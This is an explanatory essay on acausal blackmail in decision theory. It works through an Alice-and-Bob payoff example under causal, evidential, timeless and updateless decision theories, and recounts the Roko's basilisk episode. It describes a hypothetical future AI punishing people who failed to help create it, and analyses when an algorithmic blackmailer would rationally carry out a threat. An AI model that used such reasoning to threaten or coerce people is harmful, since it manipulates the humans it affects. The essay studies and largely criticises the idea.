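# Acausal Blackmail in Causal and Timeless Decision Theory

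## The case of Alice and Bob, and the theories applied to it

Acausal blackmail is a threat that influences its target only through the target's own prediction of what the blackmailer would do. No message passes between them. The blackmailer may live far away or, in the best-known cases, may not exist until long after the target has decided, so nothing he does can physically affect the decision. This is why the blackmail is called "acausal". The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. Decision theorists disagree about how to choose when other people act on predictions of one's choice, and the disagreement matters to both the blackmailer and the target.

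The usual illustration comes from a wiki article that the community blog LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Bob is an algorithm that will exist after Alice's time. He will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will someday exist, so she can work out now how he will treat her, although he has never threatened her and could not have. The question is whether a threat that nobody has made can give her a reason to leave the money.

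If Bob really will treat Alice badly unless she pays, it hardly seems to matter whether she learned this from a letter or from his code. But the case assumes that Bob's code makes him punish her for not paying. By the time he runs, Alice has either paid or not, and hurting her will not get him the money. If Bob chooses what to do rather than carrying out a fixed response, he needs a reason to punish her, and Alice can follow his reasoning to see whether he has one.

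Ordinary threats have the same weakness. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) observed that carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener or is even irrational, so the threatener has to make it plausible anyway. A blackmailer who can talk to his victim can show her the photographs, or stake his reputation on going through with it. Bob can't do anything like this while Alice is deciding, so he has to rely on what she can infer about how he will choose.

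### The payoffs

Suppose we measure how much Alice and Bob care about each outcome in units of utility. If Alice pays, she loses 100 units and Bob gains 100. If Bob punishes her, she loses 1,000 and he loses 10, since he has to spend something to inflict the punishment. For simplicity, good treatment just means that Bob leaves her alone, which doesn't change either one's utility.

| | Bob leaves Alice alone | Bob punishes Alice |
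|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | Alice −100, Bob +100 | Alice −1,100, Bob +90 |
| Alice refuses | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice −1,000, Bob −10 |

Whatever Alice has done, Bob is 10 better off if he leaves her alone. He profits from the threat only if it works and he never has to carry it out.

Because Bob acts after Alice, he can follow a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each thing he might observe. The blackmailing policy is to punish Alice if she refused and leave her alone if she paid. Alice loses 100 by paying, whether Bob is certain to follow this policy or never punishes anyone. If she refuses, she loses 1,000 in the first case and nothing in the second.

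Alice may not be certain which Bob she faces. The standard approach in such cases is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If Alice gives probability *p* to Bob's punishing a refusal, and is sure that he would leave a payer alone, paying has an expected utility of −100 and refusing has −1,000*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.1. If she thinks the chance of punishment is 5%, refusing has an expected utility of −50 and she should keep her money. At 50%, it has an expected utility of −500 and she should pay.

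That calculation takes *p* as given. It leaves open what Alice should believe about Bob, and whether the way she makes decisions should affect that belief.

### Newcomb's problem and three ways of choosing

Decision theorists usually test their theories on Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the field in 1969. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, retells it at the start of *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the paper that sets out his own theory. A being called the Predictor offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. The Predictor put the million in box B if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. It has since gone away,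 and nothing you do can change what is in the boxes. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the Predictor has been right 99% of the time.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent's choice has no causal effect on what is in box B, a condition known as causal independence. Let *q* be the probability that the million is already there. Taking only box B has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *q*, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000, because the predictor foresaw this choice.

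Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. If you learned that you had taken only box B, you would be 99% confident that it held the million, so taking one box has an expected value of $990,000. If you learned that you had taken both boxes, you would see only a 1% chance of the million plus the sure $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only box B and usually gets the million.

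Both kinds of agent want money and maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky points out that they differ only in the probabilities they assign to the consequences of an act. Causal theorists say that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, as an eccentric might pay anyone who believes that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays for a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, and that anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. The reply shows that the game isn't rigged against one school of thought, but not that a person facing two filled boxes should leave $1,000 behind, which causal theorists still deny.

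EDT has a difficult case of its own. Suppose a gene makes people both inclined to chew gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. In Yudkowsky's version, 89% of carriers who chew gum die of abscesses, against 99% of carriers who don't. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the risk for both groups, so a CDT agent chews. But deciding to chew is evidence of having the gene, so a simple EDT agent abstains and raises her own risk of death. Some evidential theorists argue that their rule, applied properly, avoids this result.

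Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which an agent takes one box and also chews the gum. In timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its computation everywhere that computation is run or predicted. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 blog post that preceded the paper, gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you see 56,088 on the Martian display, you know what the Venusian one shows. Neither machine affects the other, but they match because they are doing the same calculation. Two choices are logically correlated when they match in this way, either because they come from the same computation or because one comes from a computation and the other from an accurate model of it.

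An accurate Predictor has modeled a TDT agent's reasoning in advance. When she asks what would happen if her reasoning ended in "take both", she therefore supposes that the Predictor's model of her ended there too, and that box B is empty. If her reasoning ended in "take only B", she supposes the box is full, so she takes only B. The gene in the gum case contains no model of her reasoning and doesn't depend on what she decides, so she treats her chance of having it as the same either way and chews.

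Bob's position resembles that of the person facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem. Alice is the Predictor because she has modelled him in advance, and the money is already there or missing when he acts. If Bob follows CDT, he sees that the past is settled and that punishing would leave him 10 worse off. If he follows TDT, he can notice that Alice has, in effect, a copy of his source code, so she will have predicted whatever he concludes about punishing people who refuse.

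The comparison with Newcomb's problem is limited in two ways. Newcomb's Predictor has nothing at stake, whereas Alice loses 100 by paying and might refuse no matter what she predicts. Also, someone who takes only box B gives up $1,000 and collects the million in the same game, whereas Bob spends his 10 only if Alice has refused and his threat has already failed.

### Blackmailer and target

Bob is the blackmailer and Alice is the target, and the same decision theory can have quite different implications for each. Discussions often conflate the two roles. For example, "CDT refuses blackmail" could mean that a blackmailer who follows CDT will not carry out his threat, or that a target who follows CDT will not pay. On the numbers above, only the claim about the blackmailer holds in general.

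If Bob follows CDT, he leaves Alice alone after she refuses, because he would lose 10 by punishing her and gain nothing. Alice foresees this and keeps her money. This is the reasoning behind the Alignment Forum article's claim that a CDT Bob would be unable to blackmail Alice. It relies entirely on Bob's theory, so Alice could follow almost any theory and still be safe, provided she understands him.

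Now suppose that Alice is the one who follows CDT and that she has good evidence that Bob will punish a refusal. Perhaps he follows some other theory, or his designers built him to punish and he has no choice. Paying will cause him to leave her alone, so she pays if she puts the chance of punishment above one in ten.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that agents who follow their theory "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas". This claim is about targets, and it is compatible with the claim that it is reassuring for a blackmailer to follow CDT. Treating the two claims as rivals and asking which theory is "better at blackmail" would be a mistake, because Alice and Bob may follow different theories, and the outcome depends on which theory each follows and what each knows about the other.

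### How TDT, UDT and FDT are related

TDT is closely related to two other theories, and people sometimes use the three names interchangeably. In 2009, the cryptographer Wei Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish his theory soon, so he put together his own from ideas then circulating on LessWrong. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) imagines an agent that knows its own program and asks what would follow if that program, given its present input, returned one output instead of another. The consequences include whatever happens in any other program that must logically give the same output. This is close to TDT, but the agent uses its observations differently.

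Dai's example is a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is a good one, since it gains the agent $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). But once the coin has landed heads, the agent can see that it will get nothing in return for paying.

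Under Dai's theory, later called updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, so it hands over the $100. A TDT agent, on the usual reading, keeps the money, because it conditions on what it already knows, including the coin's result, before it considers its options. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky allowed that Dai and another contributor, Nesov, might have solved a problem that his own theory had left open.

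Once Alice has refused, Bob too must decide whether to accept a loss now for a benefit that could have come only if things had gone differently. If he takes her refusal as settled, he may see no point in punishing her, even if he cares about logical correlations, but if he follows whichever policy looked best beforehand, he may punish her anyway. Alice, likewise, might adopt a policy of never paying and keep to it even after learning that this particular Bob will punish her.

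In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares named TDT's successor functional decision theory (FDT). They list TDT and Dai's UDT among its forerunners. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, whereas a CDT agent asks which physical act would. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) had already identified two ideas behind this line of work. The first is policy selection, which means choosing a whole policy instead of a single act. The second is the logical counterfactual, a supposition about what would be the case if a computation had a different output. TDT relies on logical counterfactuals, and the most popular version of UDT adds policy selection.

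Yudkowsky put off formally stating the TDT algorithm because he wanted to add further steps to it. According to the Alignment Forum article, UDT is not fully formalised either, and nobody has formally demonstrated that a theory of this family would give in to blackmail. Because TDT is unfinished, any claim that a TDT agent would pay, or would punish, is partly a proposal about how to complete the theory.

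### Where the idea came from

LessWrong's decision theorists were already discussing blackmail in early 2010. *The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. In it, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him, though revealing it would ruin them both. If he can credibly commit to the threat, she pays and he never has to carry it out.

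That July, a LessWrong user named Roko suggested the version that made the subject notorious: a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would have pushed them to give more. Here the potential donor is Alice and the AI is Bob, except that this Bob is supposed to be benevolent. Roko imagined an AI pursuing humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for a goal that would reflect what people want while leaving room for moral progress. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible because it could do so much good, and Roko thought this gave it a motive for acausal blackmail.

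Roko offered this as a reason not to build such an AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) stresses this because many later readers took the post for an appeal for donations. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to raise a mob with pitchforks than money, Roko replied that he sided with the mob. He wanted to replace the proposed goal with one under which the AI could not use negative incentives on people who work to reduce existential risk.

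Yudkowsky responded angrily, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from the site for several years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, and doubted that anyone knew enough about a future AI to be in Alice's position, but had worried that some variant of the argument might work. Other users broadly rejected the argument too. The commenters' main objection was that an AI that already exists would gain nothing by punishing people for what they had failed to do before it was built. This account of users' views comes from LessWrong's own contributors, and the ban made it harder to find out what users thought. However, Bensinger notes that critics who described the forum as frightened never showed how many of its users believed the argument.

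## Why a causal decision theorist would not carry out the threat

Commenters objected to Roko that punishing past acts gains nothing. Causal decision theory (CDT) expresses this objection as a short calculation, which shows that Bob shouldn't carry out the threat, whatever he believes about Alice. But the calculation relies on a way of imagining alternatives that CDT's critics reject. It also assumes that Bob doesn't enjoy punishing people and that nobody he might want to impress is watching.

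### The rule

To compare two acts, an agent has to imagine performing each and decide what else would be different. A CDT agent holds fixed only what her act does not affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who breaks this rule by reasoning that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass his exam, and also wasted if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to hold the result fixed, even though studying would make him more likely to pass.

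Yudkowsky and Soares state the rule using a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a probability distribution *P* over the relevant variables and a graph *G*, whose arrows show which variables affect which. To make an intervention, do(Act = *a*), she sets the variable for her act to *a*, follows the arrows outward, and recalculates everything that depends on it. All the other variables keep their old probabilities. If *x* is what she has observed and *V* is the value of the outcome, then

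CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*),

where E means expected value. An EDT agent uses almost the same formula, but she conditions on Act = *a*, as if she had just learned that she had performed the act, instead of intervening. Conditioning preserves every correlation between her act and the rest of the world. Intervening preserves only the correlations that her act causes.

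The philosophers who founded CDT didn't use graphs. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) developed a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter six years earlier. On their version, the agent considers statements of the form "if I did *A*, outcome *O* would result" and weights the value of each outcome by the probability of the statement:

*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(if I did *A*, *O* would result) × *V*(*O*).

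David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), used what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account, *K*, of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now:

*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*K*) × *V*(*A* and *K*).

The agent cannot affect which *K* is true, so she uses the same probabilities for every act. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the two formulas agree if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce, given some further assumptions about how to describe outcomes. They can disagree when an act's outcome depends on chance. Suppose you could pay $100 for a bet on a coin toss that returns $1 if you win. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both have probability zero, and the Gibbard–Harper formula gives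 this terrible bet a value of zero. Lewis avoids the problem by letting *K* specify the chances. Alice and Bob's case doesn't involve a coin toss, so all three versions of the rule agree on what Bob should do.

### Where Alice's act sits in the graph

Bob's source code comes first in his graph. Alice has read the code, so an arrow runs from it to her prediction, and another runs from her prediction to her act. The code also has an arrow to Bob's act. So does Alice's act, because Bob learns whether she paid before he decides what to do. Both acts have arrows to the payoffs. No arrow runs from Bob's act back to Alice's, which comes earlier in the graph.

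When Bob imagines punishing Alice, he therefore changes only his own act and its effects, which are her suffering and his expense. He holds fixed her choice to pay or refuse, her prediction, and his own code, even if a program with that code could never have punished her. This assumes that Bob knows he is the real Bob and not a simulation that Alice is running to decide whether to pay.

Alice can't reason in the same way about her own act. Bob can hold her act fixed because he has no influence over it, but her paying might cause him to leave her alone. So although she does 100 better in the payoff table by refusing, whether or not Bob punishes her, she would be making the student's mistake if she concluded from this that she should refuse.

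### What the threat and the promise cost Bob

Let *p* now be Bob's probability that Alice paid, rather than her probability that he will punish a refusal. Intervening on his own behaviour doesn't change *p*, so he uses the same *p* to evaluate every policy. The table includes a policy of rewarding payment, assuming that the reward also lowers his payoff by 10.

| Bob's policy | Bob's utility if Alice paid | Bob's utility if Alice refused | Expected utility |
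|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Alice alone | +100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Punish a refusal | +100 | −10 | 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) |
| Reward a payment | +90 | 0 | 90*p* |

If Bob thinks the probability that Alice paid is *p*, the policy of punishing a refusal is worth 10(1 − *p*) less to him than leaving her alone. When *p* is 50%, punishing a refusal is worth 45 and leaving her alone is worth 50. When *p* is 90%, the values are 89 and 90. The two policies are equal only when he is certain that she paid, because then he expects not to have to punish her.

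If Bob learns that Alice refused, punishing her gets him −10 and leaving her alone gets him 0. Neither choice gets him the 100 units he would have received if she had given in.

In some problems, a CDT agent's best option changes once she expects to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow, having already predicted where the man will be. If the man expects to stay, he calculates that he should flee to Aleppo, but once he expects to flee, he calculates that he should stay. They count this against CDT. Bob doesn't have this problem, because after a refusal, sparing Alice leaves him 10 better off whatever he expected to do. Someone could think that CDT is wrong about the man in Damascus and still accept what it implies for Bob.

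The reasoning that protects Alice from Bob's threats also makes his promise of a reward fail. Suppose the reward is worth 150 to Alice. If she paid and he rewarded her, she would end up with +50 and Bob with +90. Both would be better off than if she refused and he did nothing, which leaves each with 0. But once Alice has paid, Bob already has his 100, and rewarding her would reduce it to 90. Alice can foresee that he won't do it, so she keeps her money and the trade doesn't happen.

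The two policies still differ in how much Bob expects to lose, because he has to carry out a threat only when it fails but has to keep a promise whenever it works. If he is nearly certain that Alice paid, he expects to lose almost nothing under the blackmailing policy and almost the full 10 under the rewarding policy.

### Does Bob have to think that his choice is independent of Alice's?

People sometimes explain CDT by saying that a CDT agent assumes his decision is independent of everyone else's. This could mean any of the following:

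- Bob's act does not cause Alice's.
- Bob's act is no evidence about what Alice did.
- Bob should ignore any such evidence when he chooses.

Bob doesn't cause Alice to pay or refuse, since she acts first. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject CDT, say explicitly that an agent following their own theory doesn't need to believe in backward causation either.

The claim that Bob's act is no evidence about Alice's is much harder to defend. Bob's code influences both Alice's decision and his own, so it plays a similar role to the gene in the chewing-gum case. If Alice has read the code carefully and Bob finds himself inclined to punish refusals, he should become more confident that she expected punishment.

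A CDT Bob can accept this and still disregard it. Gallow (2020) says in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* that orthodox causal theorists agree an act can be evidence about things outside your control, but think you should ignore this evidence when deciding what to do. They think that someone who chooses an act because it would be good news is confusing signs of a good outcome with ways of producing one.

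To see how much information Bob might be setting aside, suppose he hasn't yet heard what Alice did. He thinks she had a 90% chance of predicting his policy correctly, and that she paid only if she expected him to punish a refusal. If he learned that he would follow the blackmailing policy, he would be 90% confident she had paid, so the policy has an evidential expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10, or 89. If he learned that he would never punish anyone, he would put the chance that she had paid at only 10%, for an expected utility of 10. If Bob followed EDT and had to settle on a policy at this point, he would choose blackmail.

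A CDT Bob could agree with each of those conditional probabilities. But if he starts out thinking he is equally likely to follow either policy, his overall probability that Alice paid is 50%, and he uses that figure to evaluate both policies. Blackmail is then worth 45 and leaving her alone is worth 50. When he sees that this reasoning favours leaving her alone, he will realise that Alice probably saw it too, and his probability that she paid will fall towards 10%. At 10%, blackmail is worth 1 and leaving her alone is worth 10, so he has even less reason to blackmail her.

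The disagreement between CDT and EDT disappears if Bob waits until he knows that Alice refused. His act can't give him more evidence about whether she paid, because he already knows that she didn't. An EDT Bob would therefore spare her too, to save 10 units. Yudkowsky and Soares get a similar result for a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Once an agent can see the million, she takes both boxes whether she follows CDT or EDT. So Bob needs CDT's rule about ignoring evidence to spare Alice only if he commits to a policy before he finds out what she did.

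### The objection to holding Alice's act fixed

Yudkowsky and Soares think that CDT agents imagine alternatives incorrectly. Suppose that Alice is a perfect predictor, that she refused to pay, and that Bob left her alone. A CDT Bob believes that if he had punished her, she would still have refused and he would have lost 10. But then a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. On their view, when Bob imagines changing his decision, he should imagine Alice's prediction changing with it.

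They also deny that dominance gives Bob an independent reason to spare her. One act dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse, holding everything else fixed. But people who disagree about how to imagine alternatives will also disagree about what to hold fixed, so each decision theory has its own version of dominance. I think this argument is right.

Punishing leaves Bob 10 worse off whatever Alice did, but anyone who thinks that her act should vary with his will not find this persuasive.

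Bob need not be confused about how well Alice predicts him. Gibbard, writing about games between rational players, points out that a player who works out the rational move can expect his opponent to have anticipated it, but cannot reasonably think that his opponent would have anticipated him no matter what he did. Likewise, Bob can be sure that Alice foresaw his leniency without believing that she would also have foreseen him carrying out the threat. This is a good reply if Alice predicted him by working out what a rational agent would do. It is weaker if she ran his exact code, because then it is hard to see how he could have carried out the threat without her foreseeing it.

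Ordinary game theory makes the same assumption, since each player asks how he would do if he changed his strategy and everyone else kept theirs. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) drops this assumption and studies players whose opponents would have predicted them correctly whatever they had chosen. These players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. This shows that a theory can be coherent without holding the other player's choice fixed. It doesn't show that Bob ought to use that theory, and he could know every physical fact about Alice without settling whether he should.

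Some causal theorists want to relax the rule against using evidence. Gallow proposes that an agent should count the news that her act is in a position to improve the world, but still ignore the news that the world is already good. This revision doesn't seem to help a blackmailer. If Bob finds that he follows the blackmailing policy, he might infer that Alice has probably paid, but this is news that the world is already good for him. Punishing her would never improve it.

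### Empty threats in game theory

Economists make a similar argument about threats between people who can observe each other's moves. Thomas Schelling made the credibility of such threats a major subject in the 1960s, and Reinhard Selten gave game theorists a formal way to exclude threats that nobody would carry out.

Selten was improving on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only his own. In one Nash equilibrium of Alice and Bob's game, she pays and he would have punished a refusal. Alice would lose 1,000 instead of 100 if she switched to refusing. Bob gets 100 whether or not he would have punished her, so he wouldn't gain by switching either. In another equilibrium, she refuses and he never punishes anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that what a player would do at a point the game never reaches doesn't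 affect whether his strategy meets Nash's condition, which is why the blackmailing equilibrium meets it. In Bob's calculation, the blackmailing equilibrium is the case where *p* is 1 and he loses nothing by threatening.

Selten's stricter condition, subgame perfection, requires the strategies to also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game from some point onward that could be played as a separate game. Starting with Bob's move, we find that he leaves Alice alone whether she paid or refused, so she refuses. These strategies form the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

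In his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics, which Selten shared, Mäler pointed out that Selten's method excludes empty promises as well as empty threats. It therefore excludes Bob's promise of a reward, even though he and Alice would both be better off if she could rely on it. To get that benefit, they would have to change the game, for example by giving Bob a way to bind himself before Alice decides.

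Some philosophers deny that a rational act must be worthwhile when the agent performs it. MacIntosh (2022) contrasts the received view, on which a rational act must advance the agent's aims, with two theories by David Gauthier. On Gauthier's 1984 theory, it can be rational to carry out a threat to retaliate if forming the intention advanced one's aims by influencing other people. By 1994 he had restricted this to assurances, such as an intention to cooperate with someone who cooperates in return. A CDT agent has no basis for treating promises more favourably than threats, since carrying out either would leave him worse off and could not change what has already happened.

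Even Gauthier's earlier theory doesn't obviously give Bob a reason to punish Alice. It justifies retaliation on the grounds that the threatener's intention influences the person threatened, but Bob doesn't form any intentions until after Alice has decided. He would have to argue that she responded to his future intention by reading his code, and that goes beyond the causal influence an ordinary threatener relies on.

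### When Bob has an ordinary reason to punish

The argument applies only to a single choice by someone who doesn't value punishment for its own sake and whose choice won't affect how anyone treats him later. In other cases, a CDT agent may carry out a threat.

Suppose Bob is vengeful. The utilities in the table should include everything he cares about, so if he gets 15 units of satisfaction from hurting someone who refused him, and still loses 10 units by doing it, punishing Alice leaves him 5 better off. Under CDT, he should then punish her. Alice can learn this from his code, which gives her good reason to take the threat seriously. Whether a CDT Bob is harmless therefore depends partly on his preferences.

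Onlookers can have the same effect. Suppose that Carol, another potential target, will decide whether to pay Bob after seeing how he treats Alice. If punishing Alice raises the chance that Carol pays him 100 from 20% to 50%, he spends 10 to gain an expected 30. He gains overall if the increase is more than 10 percentage points. With ten such onlookers, an increase of slightly more than one point each would be enough. Bob's choice causally affects their decisions, so a CDT agent counts them like any other consequence.

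Whether Bob can build a reputation this way depends on what Carol knows. If she is certain that he dislikes spending the 10 and that she is his last target, she can work out that he won't punish her, whatever he did to Alice. He then gains nothing by punishing Alice. The same reasoning applies to any series of targets with a known end, working backwards from the last target.

Selten's "chain store paradox", which Econlib gives as an example of subgame perfection, has this structure. A company with branches in many towns faces a possible competitor in each one. Starting a price war costs it more than tolerating the competitor, so its only reason to fight is to deter competitors in later towns. In the last town there are no later competitors to deter, so the company won't fight there. Everyone can see this, so fighting in the town before would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies all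 the way back to the first town. The result is paradoxical because a tough reputation seems so obviously useful.

The reasoning fails if nobody knows which encounter will be the last, or if the targets are unsure what Bob wants. If Carol thinks he might be vengeful, seeing him punish Alice will make her more confident that he is. Bob may therefore find it worthwhile to punish Alice even if he dislikes punishing people.

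Acausal blackmail therefore requires Alice to understand Bob well enough to predict him without any signal, whereas Bob can build a reputation with Carol only if she is uncertain enough about him to learn something from what he does. Both conditions can hold, since Alice and Carol are different people. When they do, Alice can read in Bob's code that he will punish her to impress Carol, and the threat against her is credible even though he follows CDT.

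Roko's AI would have less use for this sort of reputation, because once it exists, donors can no longer hasten its creation. It might still want a general reputation for punishing people who fail to help it, but then it would have an ordinary causal reason to punish past donors, which is to influence what other people do in the future.

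## How a timeless decision theorist could come to carry it out

When deciding whether to punish Alice, a CDT Bob treats her prediction of his act as fixed, while a TDT Bob treats it as changing with his act. This can give the TDT Bob a reason to adopt the blackmailing policy, provided that Alice predicts him well and pays when she expects punishment. It is much less clear whether he also has a reason to hurt her once she has refused. TDT and UDT may disagree about this, although people who retell the story often say that "a TDT or UDT agent" could carry out the threat.

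### A node for the output of a computation

In Bob's causal graph, arrows run from his source code to Alice's prediction and to his own act. In an ordinary causal graph, if you know everything about a common cause, you learn nothing more about one of its effects by observing the other. For example, a drop in air pressure makes the barometer fall and brings a storm, but if you already know the pressure, you learn nothing about the storm by checking the barometer. Statisticians say that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

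Yudkowsky argues that computations break this rule. He imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every part of both machines, but you haven't done the multiplication. A trustworthy source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each machine a 50% chance of displaying the first number. If your knowledge of the hardware screened off one display from the other, you would have to give a 25% chance to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. But while you might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian machine shows 669,186, you wouldn't pay ten cents for one that wins $100 if the machines disagree in this way. You know all the physics of both machines, but you don't know the product, and both displays depend on it.

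He therefore adds a node to the graph for the output of the computation, with arrows to both displays. Nobody can observe this node directly, but you can learn its value by looking at something physical that carries out the computation, such as a third calculator. He claims only that our uncertainty about the output behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, not that the multiplication physically acts on the calculators.

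Timeless decision theory also treats an agent's decision as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place. A computation here is an algorithm applied to particular inputs, so it has a single fixed output. Multiplication is an algorithm, for example, while 678 × 987 is a computation. Bob's program is an algorithm, and "Bob's program, given the news that Alice refused" is a computation. Alice works through this computation when she considers what would happen if she kept her money. If she then pays, Bob himself never runs it.

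Let *C* be the output of that computation. In a TDT graph, one arrow runs from *C* to what Bob does after a refusal and another runs from *C* to Alice's prediction. Her prediction still has an arrow to her decision, and Bob's act still has no arrow to anything in Alice's time. In the notation that the last section used for CDT, the core of the procedure is to choose

the output *c* that maximises E(*V* | do(*C* = *c*)).

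A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which does not change Alice's prediction. A timeless decision theorist instead sets *C* to "punish", which also changes her prediction and therefore whether she pays. This procedure is still incomplete because it lacks the CDT formula's second term, Obs = *x*, which represents what the agent has observed and matters a great deal to Bob.

Yudkowsky defends the extra node partly by comparing how an agent sees himself with how he sees others. An onlooker who learned that a blackmailer had punished his target would conclude that an accurate model of the blackmailer had probably predicted this. A causal theorist can draw the same conclusion about every other blackmailer. But when he is the blackmailer, he cuts his act off from its causes and chooses with a graph in which the act has no connection to his target's model. Yudkowsky thinks he should use the same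 graph for himself as for anyone else in his position. The causal theorist can answer that describing an act is different from choosing one, and Yudkowsky allows that someone could use his graphs to calculate probabilities without adopting his rule for choosing.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or betray the other. They get $200 each if both cooperate and $100 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets $300 and the other gets nothing. In the twin version of this prisoner's dilemma, the players are copies of the same program, running in identical rooms with identical instructions.

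A CDT player treats the other copy's choice as fixed. Betraying earns the player $300 instead of $200 if the other copy cooperates, and $100 instead of nothing if it betrays. Betraying earns $100 more either way, so both copies betray and each gets $100.

A TDT player sees one computation running in two rooms. If it outputs "cooperate", both copies cooperate and each gets $200. If it outputs "betray", each gets only $100, so the player cooperates. The player doesn't consider the $300 outcome because the same computation would have to produce different outputs in the two rooms. Neither copy needs to care about the other or send it a message.

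The match can also be imperfect. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *m*, whichever choice you make, cooperating is worth 200*m* and betraying is worth 100*m* + 300(1 − *m*). The two are equal when *m* is 0.75. When *m* is 0.9, cooperating is worth $180 and betraying $120.

Most opponents aren't copies. In a 2009 post about problems he couldn't solve, Yudkowsky claims that two TDT agents will still cooperate if each knows that the other follows TDT, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Each can see that the other faces the same problem with the same information, and so expects the other to reach the same answer. A commenter objected that identical strategies don't guarantee identical behaviour, since two players who both decide by tossing a coin will often act differently. Another thought that inferring "this player will do whatever I do" from "this player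 is like me" would require stronger proof of likeness than any human could offer.

The coin-tossing objection has little force in the twin case, where neither player gains by randomising. The worry about likeness is harder to dismiss, but Bob can partly avoid it. Alice has different options and preferences from his, and may follow a different decision theory, but he only needs her decision to depend on his in a way he knows. In the same post, Yudkowsky says that his theory works only when the other agent's decision is a function of the TDT agent's choice alone. A target who pays if and only if she predicts punishment fits this description, but Yudkowsky had no general method for agents who each respond to the way the other responds.

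### Bob's calculation before he hears from Alice

Suppose Bob must choose a policy before he learns whether Alice paid. She pays if and only if she predicts that he would punish a refusal, and her prediction is correct with probability *q*, whichever policy he chooses.

If his policy is to blackmail her, she foresees it with probability *q* and pays him 100. Otherwise she refuses and he spends 10 on punishing her, so the policy is worth 100*q* − 10(1 − *q*). If his policy is to leave her alone, he gets money only when she wrongly expects punishment, so that policy is worth 100(1 − *q*).

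| Chance that Alice predicts correctly | Punish a refusal | Leave Alice alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 50 |
| 60% | 56 | 40 |
| 90% | 89 | 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

The two policies are equally good when *q* is 11/21, or about 0.52, so Alice has to predict only slightly better than a coin toss before blackmail looks worthwhile. The threshold is this low because Bob would gain ten times what he would lose by punishing her. If he lost 100 by punishing her instead of 10, she would have to be right more than two thirds of the time.

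Yudkowsky represents this kind of imperfect prediction with an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, and a probability that the two match. The arrow points that way because a competent predictor would revise her model if the agent's program changed, but an error in her model wouldn't change the agent. Yudkowsky admits that this reasoning is somewhat ad hoc. He also notes that a predictor doesn't have to repeat every step of a computation to know its output. When a teacher told the young Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100, he saw that the answer was 5,050 without adding them one by one. Alice could likewise find a shortcut to the output of Bob's code.

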